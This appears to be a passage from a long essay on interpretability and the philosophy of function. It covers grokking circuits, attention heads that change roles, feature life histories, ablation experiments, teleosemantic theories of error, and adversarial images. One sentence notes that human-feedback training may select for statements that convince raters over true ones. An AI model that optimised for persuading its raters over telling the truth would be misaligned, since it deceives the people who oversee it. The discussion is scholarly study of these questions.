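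The main practical obstacle is limited access to training records. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra says that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. The evidence therefore comes mostly from small, open models.

### A circuit older than its success

The clearest record comes from a network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

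The network soon got every training sum right but failed on the rest, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles of *a* and *b*, and gives every possible answer *c* a score made up of terms like this:

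cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network uses five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One would not be enough, because with *k* = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five terms counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one about 1.4. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before.

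Once the researchers knew the circuit, they could look for it earlier in training. They tracked the network's loss with only the five frequencies left in, and again with only those five taken out. Both measures changed steadily before the accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the answers, then gradually built the circuit while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally weight decay removed the memorising parts. The accuracy jumped in this last phase, when the circuit already existed, so someone who watched only the network's answers would have dated the circuit much too late.

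The training record also limits what the circuit can be for. Its most impressive effect is that it correctly answers sums that weren't in the training data, but those sums never entered the loss, so training can't have kept the circuit for getting them right. Training can only have kept it for its answers to the training sums, presumably because it produces them with smaller weights than memorising does. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking when they trained without weight decay or a similar pressure. The circuit gets new sums right because the same computation also works on them.

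*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how training selects these frequencies by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings lead to different circuits for the same sums. So the task alone doesn't determine which circuit forms, even if each one lasts because it adds correctly.

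### Heads that change jobs

In a larger model, a part can stop doing a job that the model still does. Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuit that completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, where certain attention heads copy the right name to the end. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, head 6 in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The model's main head for continuing sequences, such as "Thursday" after "Wednesday", weakened near the end of training, just as a head in another layer began doing the same task.

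The model's performance and method both stayed stable through these changes. Tigges and colleagues divided the method into three steps and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each. The scores were generally above 50 per cent and did not shift dramatically when individual heads began or stopped taking part. The researchers did not establish how one head replaces another, and they studied only simple tasks in one family of models.

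This affects what we assign a purpose to. If training preserves the copying but not the particular head that does it, then "this head is for copying names" may be true after 20 billion tokens of training and false after 40 billion. Graham's condition that selection must be recent gives the same result here as it does for the penguin's flippers.

Some heads seem to change jobs during training, which makes them candidates for repurposed parts. The best-known example begins with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises its probability. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each token with the one before it.

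Induction heads form quite suddenly during training, and at the same time models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), took this as evidence that the heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. In-context learning means picking up a task from the input text, with no change to the model's weights.

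Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that other heads matter more than induction heads when a model has to infer a task from a few examples. They call these function-vector heads, because their output carries a summary of the task. If researchers take a head's average output on country–capital examples, for instance, and insert it when the model is given scrambled examples, the model becomes more likely to name the right capital. Removing function-vector heads damaged performance on tasks the model had to infer from examples. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing heads at random.

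Yin and Steinhardt then looked at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads early on and did so less as they took on their new role, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

The heads may have changed jobs, as feathers did, or they may now do both jobs and score lower on induction only because their attention is divided. Yin and Steinhardt consider both readings and prefer the first, since removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still does a lot of damage. But some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, which the first reading doesn't explain. Scores for what a head does at each checkpoint also can't establish that training kept the head because of that behaviour,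 in either role.

### Features with life histories

These studies followed parts that researchers had already singled out. In the preprint *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to follow every feature they could find in two small Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000.

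They then had to match the features at one checkpoint with those at the next. They ran the same 20,000 tokens through both versions of the model and calculated how closely each pair of features rose and fell together. They paired the features one to one to maximize the total correlation, then rejected any pair with a correlation below 0.5. They counted a feature as dead if it had no match at the next checkpoint, and as born if it had none at the previous one. The method therefore identifies a feature by what it responds to, even if its direction in the layer changes. In most cases the direction kept changing long after the responses had settled.

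Stecher and colleagues called a feature persistent if its matches held in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Only 51 features qualified in the smaller model, out of 2,408 active at the end, and 49 out of 4,114 in the larger. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger were already present at step 1,000, when the models still predicted text badly.

To test whether the persistent features mattered, the researchers removed all of them at once from all four layers of the finished model. They compared the damage with the damage from removing a similar number of less persistent features, which were also broad and in the same layers, and from removing narrow features. The table shows the rise in loss, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

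| Features removed | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad but less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 means that the model's probability for the correct next token typically falls to about 41 per cent of what it was. In the smaller model, the intervals for the two broad groups overlap a good deal, so it is uncertain whether the more persistent broad features matter more than the less persistent ones. The difference is clear in the larger model, although the narrow features also matter more there than the less persistent broad ones.

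In an appendix, Stecher and colleagues divided the smaller model's 51 persistent features by how confidently a language model could describe them. Removing the 32 describable features, which respond to things like linking words and word endings, raised the loss by only 0.001. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised it by 0.91, though with a very wide interval (0.06 to 2.55). So, as a group, the features whose jobs were easiest to describe were the ones whose removal hurt the model's performance least.

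A feature may also seem to die only because the next autoencoder missed it. Each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, and Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model share only some of their features. Repeat runs with other seeds gave similar numbers of persistent features, within 12 per cent, but these may not have been the same features. The definition also favours broad features, because a feature counted as alive only if it responded to at least 0.5 per cent of the tokens. A narrow feature near that limit can "die" after a very small change.

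Some persistent features were weakly active before training. In the smaller model, their share is about 35 per cent according to the paper's main text, roughly 40 per cent in a figure caption and 39 per cent in a table. In the larger model, it is 31 per cent. As with the face units in random networks, chance produced the response, and training then strengthened it. If training strengthened it because it was useful, the features acquired a function they didn't have at the start.

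Stecher and colleagues describe early training as selection. They suggest that broad features survive because they receive a gradient from many different tokens, but they say their evidence is correlational and covers only four layers in each of two models. Lasting a long time isn't enough evidence that a part has a purpose, since the corner weights of the one-unit network lasted without training ever touching them.

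### Taking the benefit away

Two findings would be enough to show that training kept a part for some effect, such as copying repeated text. First, the effect must have lowered the loss while the part was forming, or later while training was maintaining it. This alone doesn't distinguish the effect from others that came along with it. Second, if we remove the effect's benefit during training and leave the rest of the task unchanged, the part must fail to form, or fade if it already exists.

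We can illustrate the test with the one-unit network, which learned to answer 1 for a lit middle row and 0 for a lit middle column. We can repeat its first training step, leaving one image or the other out of the loss.

| Images that count | Response to the row | Response to the column |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Row only | 1.575 | 0.725 |
| Column only | 0.225 | 0.075 |

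The strong response to the row appears only when the row counts toward the loss. As a control, we can leave out the column instead, and the response still appears, so removing half of the loss isn't enough to prevent it. The test has to measure the effect we say the part was kept for, and a researcher who measured only selectivity would miss the result. When only the column counts, the unit still responds three times as strongly to the row as to the column, exactly as in normal training, because its response to the column has fallen further.

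The table covers only one step. When the loss includes only the column, the weights at the ends of the row have no gradient, so only weight decay would shrink them later. So if a network is trained without weight decay, the fact that an established part doesn't fade is weak evidence that it never had a function.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether one kind of part was useful during training. They studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words around them. To predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", it helps to look at "builds" and "ugly", and some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in attending to grammatically related words like these. This happens abruptly, during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model gets better at telling grammatical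 sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Chen and colleagues added a loss term that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatical partners. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds.

| Attention to grammatical partners | Loss | Grammar test | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
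| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Penalising the attention throughout training made the model worse, especially at grammar, so Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads are necessary for its grammatical abilities. This is much better evidence than removing the heads after training, because the model had all of training to learn grammar another way. By contrast, Leavitt and Morcos found that image classifiers could largely do without selective units. However, the penalty discourages every head from looking at the relevant words, not only the specialised ones, so the model may have done badly partly because it lacked information.

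Rewarding this attention, however, raised the loss even more than penalising it did. Penalising it briefly at the start of training helped slightly, though the advantage disappeared with longer training. Chen and colleagues think that the attention competes with another strategy, which appears at around 6,000 steps if the penalty is on. If they kept the penalty on much longer than that, grammatical attention never surged as it usually does. A useful part can therefore still interfere with another, as one would expect from training that follows the immediate slope of the loss.

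That experiment suppressed the part to see what would get worse. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came closer to our test by removing the reward for what induction heads do. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text, but left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same passage. These tokens, which an induction head could have predicted by copying, made up 31.7 per cent of the text.

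The copying benefit was real. After 5,000 steps, the normal model's loss on ordinary text was 2.67, and the altered model's was 3.76. When Şahin and colleagues gave the models random token sequences and then repeated them, the normal model continued the repetition correctly 93.7 per cent of the time and the altered one only 13.3 per cent. They also left out the same number of tokens at random for a third model, which scored 93.5 per cent. So the altered model copied poorly because of which tokens they left out, not how many. It also developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

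Some copying came back later, and by the end of training the altered model's accuracy on random repetitions was about a third of the normal model's. One likely reason is that copying still reduced the loss on near-duplicates, such as "National" with and without a space in front of it. When the researchers left those out of the loss as well, final accuracy was 89 per cent below the normal model's. We should expect this if the part depends on its benefit, although this stricter version also removed more than half of the text from the loss.

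The change also made training discourage copying on balance, because successful copies no longer counted, while copying still raised the loss where the earlier passage predicts the wrong token. Şahin and colleagues see signs of this in repeated passages of natural text, where the altered model's accuracy fell over time. A cleaner experiment would leave out the misleading repetitions too. The main results also come from one random seed, with two supplementary runs. Even so, this is the best evidence described here that training kept a part of a language model for a particular effect, because the heads that copy mostly failed to develop when copying no longer lowered the loss.

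The same experiment bears on the heads that seemed to change jobs. The altered model still developed function-vector heads, and they still mattered for learning from examples. On 34 tasks where the answer isn't in the text to be copied, such as giving Egypt's capital after seeing those of Greece and China, its average accuracy was 19.5 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for the normal model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 per cent, against 15.1 per cent for the normal model. An early surge of induction heads is therefore not necessary for function-vector heads to form, though many of them may still start as induction heads in ordinary training. To show that training kept those heads for their new job, someone would have to remove the benefit of learning from examples and see whether function-vector heads still formed.

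### Whether history helps with prediction

The training record may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what a network will do, because the network's output depends on its present weights and its input. The hand-set line unit and its learned copy give the same output for every image, so knowing their histories can't improve a prediction about either. Nor can history help predict the effects of further training, since two networks with the same weights will change in the same way if we continue training them in exactly the same way.

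That is all true of a network whose weights we already have, but engineers also want to know what the next network will contain if they change the data or the loss. The weights of a finished model can show that it has induction heads, but not that a model with no reward for copying would have few of them, while one with the same number of tokens left out at random would have the usual ones. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra similarly distinguishes how a model works from why it works that way.

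The training record can also help researchers decide where to test a network that nobody has fully analysed. The weights of the COVID-19 classifiers already determined how they would respond to X-rays from another hospital, but no one could have predicted those responses by reading the weights. Someone who knew that the positive and negative training images came from different sources would have had good reason to test the classifiers on such X-rays.

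How much the training record helps varies. Tigges and colleagues conclude from the stability of their circuit that an analysis of the final model often applies to earlier and later stages. When it does, the record adds little. Stecher and colleagues tried to predict at step 1,000 which features of the smaller model would persist. Only 4 of their 37 most promising candidates persisted, though that was about nine times as many as guessing would give.

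## When a part gets it wrong

The memory fault that set three of H's weights to 0 damaged the unit, but an undamaged part can also get something wrong. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, an electrician may find no fault in the device, yet people call it a false alarm because the device is there to warn them of fires.

Only the doorstop, not the stone, could fail at holding a door open, and the possibility of error is a good test of purpose in networks too. If nothing a unit could do would count as a mistake, "horse detector" only summarizes what makes it fire. Philosophers who explain meaning by function, an approach called teleosemantics, hold that a signal can be wrong about the world much as a heart can fail to pump, by not meeting the standard its function sets. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they take this standard to be purely descriptive, so it doesn't follow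 that anybody ought to do anything about the failure.

### A horse or a cow at night

The philosopher Jerry Fodor devised a theory of this kind, soon gave it up, and became one of the approach's most persistent critics. In his best-known example, somebody looks out at night, sees a cow and takes it for a horse. Suppose a unit in an image classifier similarly fires for 95 pictures of horses, 5 pictures of cows at night, and nothing else. Five of its hundred responses are mistakes if it is a horse detector, but none are if it is a detector of horses-or-cows-at-night.

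The second description fits the unit's behaviour better. Some description like it always will, because we can add whatever the unit gets wrong to the list of things it detects. This is called the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the description. It defeats any theory in which a signal simply stands for whatever causes it. It also defeats attempts to infer a unit's purpose from the correlation between its activity and its inputs, because the correlation is higher when the list includes the mistakes.

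Interpretability researchers face the same problem when a unit responds to two different things. The unit may have two jobs, or one job that it does imperfectly, and the images that activate it could be the same in both cases.

### What two training images leave open

The one-unit network learned to output 1 for a lit middle row and 0 for a lit middle column. Its unit may have been selected for detecting horizontal lines, for detecting a lit pixel at the middle left, or just for lowering the loss. The training images don't separate these purposes, since the middle-left pixel is lit exactly when there is a horizontal line. The table shows the trained network's outputs for some other images, and the outputs that two of these purposes would require.

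| Image | Network's answer | If it is for horizontal lines | If it is for the middle-left pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle row | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Top row | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle-left pixel alone | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle-right pixel alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The network does badly by both standards. The third purpose, lowering the loss, sets no standard for the new images until someone decides what the right answers are.

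Fodor argued that selection can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. The usual reply is that selection *for* a property depends on what caused the selection, so the history can support one property over the other even if the two never occur separately. Here, the weights at the two ends of the row rose by the same amount, so nothing in the history singles out the left pixel. It also didn't matter that the lit pixels formed a line. If we had scrambled the positions of the nine pixels in the same way in both images, training would have produced the same weights in scrambled places. (In a convolutional network, scrambling would matter, because each unit applies its small grid of weights to neighbouring pixels.) The history best supports the modest description that training selected the unit for responding to light on the three pixels of the middle row.

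We could give a new unit a clearer purpose by adding training images. Suppose we add the middle-left pixel alone, with 0 as the right answer. Training then drives that pixel's weight towards 0, and the other two pixels have to produce the whole response to the row. If we also add each of those two pixels alone, also with the answer 0, the unit can't get everything right, because its response to the row is the sum of its responses to the three pixels. It minimizes its total squared error by answering 0.25 to each pixel and 0.75 to the row. A later step that accepted only answers above 0.5 would then accept the row and reject the single pixels.

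The result changes if the training examples also include the other rows, with the answer 1, and the other columns, with the answer 0. The three rows together contain the same nine pixels as the three columns, so the unit's answers to the rows must add up to the same total as its answers to the columns. The right answers add up to 3 for the rows and 0 for the columns. The best the unit can do is answer 0.5 to everything. Training can't have selected this unit for detecting horizontal lines wherever they appear, because no setting of its weights would do that.

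Adding more images can't settle which step in a chain of causes to call the unit's function. The unit responded to the lit pixels. This raised the answer, which lowered the loss, and training favoured the unit because of all three steps. Neander described a similar chain in antelopes, where a gene changes the shape of haemoglobin so that it takes up more oxygen. This lets the animals graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer. Selection favoured the gene for the whole sequence, and it isn't obvious which step to call its function.

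### Frog food

Millikan and Neander choose different steps, and philosophers usually compare their views using the example of a frog. When something small, dark and moving passes by, the frog's visual system produces a certain signal, and the frog then shoots out its tongue. Most such things are flies, but suppose one is a speck of dirt. Has the signal gone wrong?

Millikan looks at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. Here the consumer is the system that catches prey. She asks what had to be true for that system's use of the signal to help earlier frogs survive. Food had to be there, so the signal stands for frog food, and it is wrong when dirt triggers it.

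Neander looks at what the frog's visual system could respond to. It isn't sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting it. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, and the signal stands for those. The signal is therefore correct when the dirt triggers it, although snapping at the dirt does the frog no good.

Unit C has a weight only on the top left pixel, and it sorted lines in training because that pixel was lit in every image of a horizontal line. If we show it a vertical line with that corner lit, it outputs 1. On Millikan's approach, this output is wrong, because it stands for a horizontal line: using it lowered the loss only when the line was horizontal. On Neander's, the output stands for a lit corner and is right, and the mistake comes afterwards, when the network treats a lit corner as a sign of a horizontal line.

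Neander's answer is more useful to someone tracing how the network computes its result. If researchers labelled C a "horizontal-line detector", they would expect it to respond to lines, but it doesn't. Neander defends her view on similar grounds, since vision scientists start their explanations of perception with visible features and only later bring in what those features are signs of.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows what is odd about Millikan's answer. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state stands for the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu would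 happily walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, and might not recognise a snorf if it saw one. Millikan accepts this result. She argues that a state needn't stand for its cause, since a tortoise can represent food as food although it can't see that a plant is nutritious.

The problem with Neander's view is that it leaves less room for error. A frog's signal is wrong if something large triggers it, or if brain damage makes the frog snap at an experimenter's hand. But a unit in an undamaged network responds exactly as its weights dictate, so if we describe what it responds to narrowly enough, it will hardly ever be wrong. Collier proposes a related alternative in *Seeing Past Causes*, on which a state stands for whatever it has the function of varying with, whether or not that thing causes it. C's output could then stand for horizontal lines after all, because it varied with them throughout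 training.

*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that philosophers generally find no earlier solution to the frog problem convincing. For networks, a researcher can avoid some of the trouble by stating both what a unit responds to and what its output helped the network get right, instead of using one label for both.

### What training pushed against

The selection account implies that interpretability researchers who want to know what an activation stands for should examine what training optimised it to respond to, and not only what it responds to now. An activation could then stand for horses even though it sometimes occurs when no horse is present. For the unit that fires at cows at night, researchers would check the training data for cows at night. The table assumes that the unit's activity makes the answer "horse" more likely.

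| Cows at night in the training data | What training did to the response | Is the response a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "cow" | Pushed it down, but not to zero | Yes, one that training failed to remove |
| Labelled "horse" by careless annotators | Pushed it up | No, judged by the loss |
| Absent | Nothing directly | Undecided |

The last row is the hardest. If the training data included no cows at night, the network's response to one is a side effect of learning to respond to horses. But so is its response to any horse that wasn't in the training data. Past selection doesn't explain why responding to the cow is a mistake and responding to the new horse is a success, unless we already know that the unit was selected for responding to horses rather than to horse-like shapes.

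Training may also have put no pressure on the unit to be accurate. A network can recognise horses well with inaccurate detectors, as long as they make mistakes on different inputs. Suppose three units output 1 or 0 as shown, and the network outputs "horse" when their total is at least 2.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | horse |
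| Cow at night | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | not a horse |
| Motorbike | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not a horse |
| Garden bench | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not a horse |

Every answer is already right, so correcting unit 1 wouldn't improve accuracy. Calling the unit a horse detector that makes mistakes about cows holds it to a standard that its training may never have applied.

The advice works only where training shaped the part in question. It allows for a part being wrong, which correlation alone doesn't, but that doesn't prove it is the correct account of error.

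### Bad predictions and later corrections

A simpler suggestion is that a response is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Somebody who takes a cow for a horse will expect to see a horse when they shine a torch on it, and they will be wrong. If they expected either animal with equal probability, "a horse or a cow at night" would accurately describe what they had in mind. This suggestion doesn't depend on a part's history, so even the random copy of the small classifier could make mistakes. Researchers can also test it by changing a unit's activity and observing what the rest of the network predicts. By this standard, Unit 1 in the table makes no mistake, because its response to the cow doesn't lead to a wrong answer.

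But we then have to explain what makes the network's final answer a prediction about an animal. The label "horse" is wrong for a picture of a cow because people use that word for horses, so a classifier's standard of correctness comes from the people who chose the labels. The problem is less serious for a network that predicts the next frame of a video, since its prediction can fail to match that frame whatever anyone thinks.

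Another suggestion is to count a response as a malfunction if selection will later work against it. For example, a friend might point out the cow's horns, and the person learns not to repeat the mistake. For a network, we could calculate whether another training step would weaken the response. If we show the one-unit network the middle-left pixel alone and set the right answer to 0, its response of 0.40 is too high, and training would reduce it. This suggestion can handle cows that were missing from the training data. However, the result depends on which answer somebody supplies. Many networks are also never retrained after their release, so their parts could never malfunction, however badly they performed. And a unit could be wrong today in one network but not in an identical one, just because an engineer plans to retrain the first network tomorrow.

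### Pictures made to fool a network

Adversarial images pose a problem for all these proposals. These are pictures that somebody has altered slightly to make a network mislabel them. An altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the network labels it "dog", often with high confidence.

Small changes can have this effect because a network adds up so many of them. Suppose a unit takes in 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1, and we brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken the rest, all by 0.01. Each change is barely visible, but together they raise the unit's total by 100. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the total by only about 1.

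Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether a network that mislabels a subtly altered picture might be responding to patterns found in real photographs, rather than malfunctioning. They altered pictures so that a trained network gave them chosen wrong labels, then built a new training set in which those labels counted as correct. A picture that still looked like a cat to people might be labelled "dog". A new network trained only on these pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Since the visible contents of its training pictures didn't match their labels, it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs of dogs.

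Photographs of dogs contain patterns that people don't notice but that help to identify dogs. Suppose training kept a unit because it responded to one of these patterns. When an adversary adds the pattern to a picture of a cat, the unit responds to exactly what it was selected to respond to. Neander's approach implies that the unit is right, while Millikan's implies that it is wrong, because the response helped only when there was a dog. If we judge by the network's prediction, "dog" is plainly wrong. On the forward-looking proposal, whether the unit is wrong depends on whether the engineers go on to train the network on altered pictures with correct labels.

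Dretske discussed a similar case in nature. Certain sea bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down to the oxygen-free sediment they need. If an experimenter holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their magnets are working as they always have, but the surroundings differ from those in which the magnets were useful. This seems the best description of many adversarial images too. The network gives its users a wrong answer, but the unit that responds to the faint pattern isn't broken.

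Some adversarial alterations may instead exploit a quirk of one network that has nothing to do with dogs, and the experiment doesn't rule this out. Researchers can check with the same method, by training a fresh network on such pictures. If it learns nothing about real dogs, the alterations probably didn't contain a useful pattern. The first network's response to them would then be a byproduct, and no part would be doing what training kept it for.

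### Predicting text and tracking the world

Language models raise the problem in another form. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, they learn only to predict text. Suppose that 60 per cent of the training passages that name Australia's capital say Sydney, and 40 per cent say Canberra. A model that gives Sydney a probability of 60 per cent matches these passages exactly. A part of the model that makes "Sydney" more likely is therefore working properly if its purpose is to predict text, but failing if its purpose is to keep track of capitals.

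Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models have states that are about the world, regardless of how users interpret them. To be about something, a state must carry information about it, and a history of learning or selection must have given the state a function involving it. They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, even though a model has only ever encountered text. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because of what others have said and written.

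For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that ultimate functions come mainly from fine-tuning with human feedback, because the people who rank the model's answers usually look for truthfulness, among other things. They conclude that the model acquires the function of making true statements, so a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. They suggest more tentatively that a model may acquire such a function briefly from examples in a prompt, such as colour names paired with numerical colour codes, or even in pre-training, if it learns a game from lists of moves. But they find no such function in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, even though its training includes images.

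The problem of the cow at night also arises here. The people who rank the answers reward what they believe to be true, so training may select for true statements or for statements that convince those people, and these differ whenever the people are mistaken. In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models are now more often part of systems that use tools. When training rewards a model for code that runs, the standard no longer depends on anyone's opinion of the code. Even then, the function belongs primarily to what the whole model produces. To extend it to an inner part, researchers would have to show that the part helped make the answers correct and that training kept it for this reason.

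In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) objects more broadly that any attempt to specify what connects words to the world only adds another description in words, whereas the connection itself, if real, is not linguistic. But a description can be correct without doing what it describes, as a description of digestion can.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pre-training can give a model functions that involve the world, because a model could learn to predict texts in an elaborate invented language whose words referred to nothing. He also finds it odd to credit fine-tuning with those functions, since it is relatively marginal and pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive. This second argument is weaker. A stage of training can select for something new even if it improves the model only a little, and developers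 can always do more fine-tuning.

Grindrod thinks a model's words can have meaning anyway, because words have histories of their own. On Millikan's account of language, a word stays in use because it does something for both speakers and hearers. If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, that history played no part in producing the marks. But a language model produces a word partly because of how people have used it, so the word keeps its function. This would explain how a model's statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia can be false. It doesn't imply that the parts that produced the statement have a purpose, just as a false sentence in a book doesn't mean the printing press has failed.

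Mallory examines inner states in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a paper in *Mind & Language* that applies an approach like Millikan's to a method of producing word embeddings. The main example in Mallory's lecture on this work is Word2Vec, an early method that involves no fine-tuning. On this analysis, an embedding both describes something and directs what happens next, as a beaver's tail splash both signals danger and sends other beavers diving for cover. An embedding describes the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding of "horse" would therefore be wrong if it misrepresented where the word "horse" occurs in text, whatever horses are like.

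This gives inner states a definite way to be wrong that doesn't depend on fine-tuning or users. It also fits what pre-training rewards, though pre-training may indirectly reward tracking facts too. Careful writers say that Australia's capital is Canberra, so a model that can tell careful writers from careless ones will predict both kinds of text better. It might do this with a part that tracks which city is the capital. But predicting what careful writers say lowers the loss even when they are wrong, as they sometimes are.
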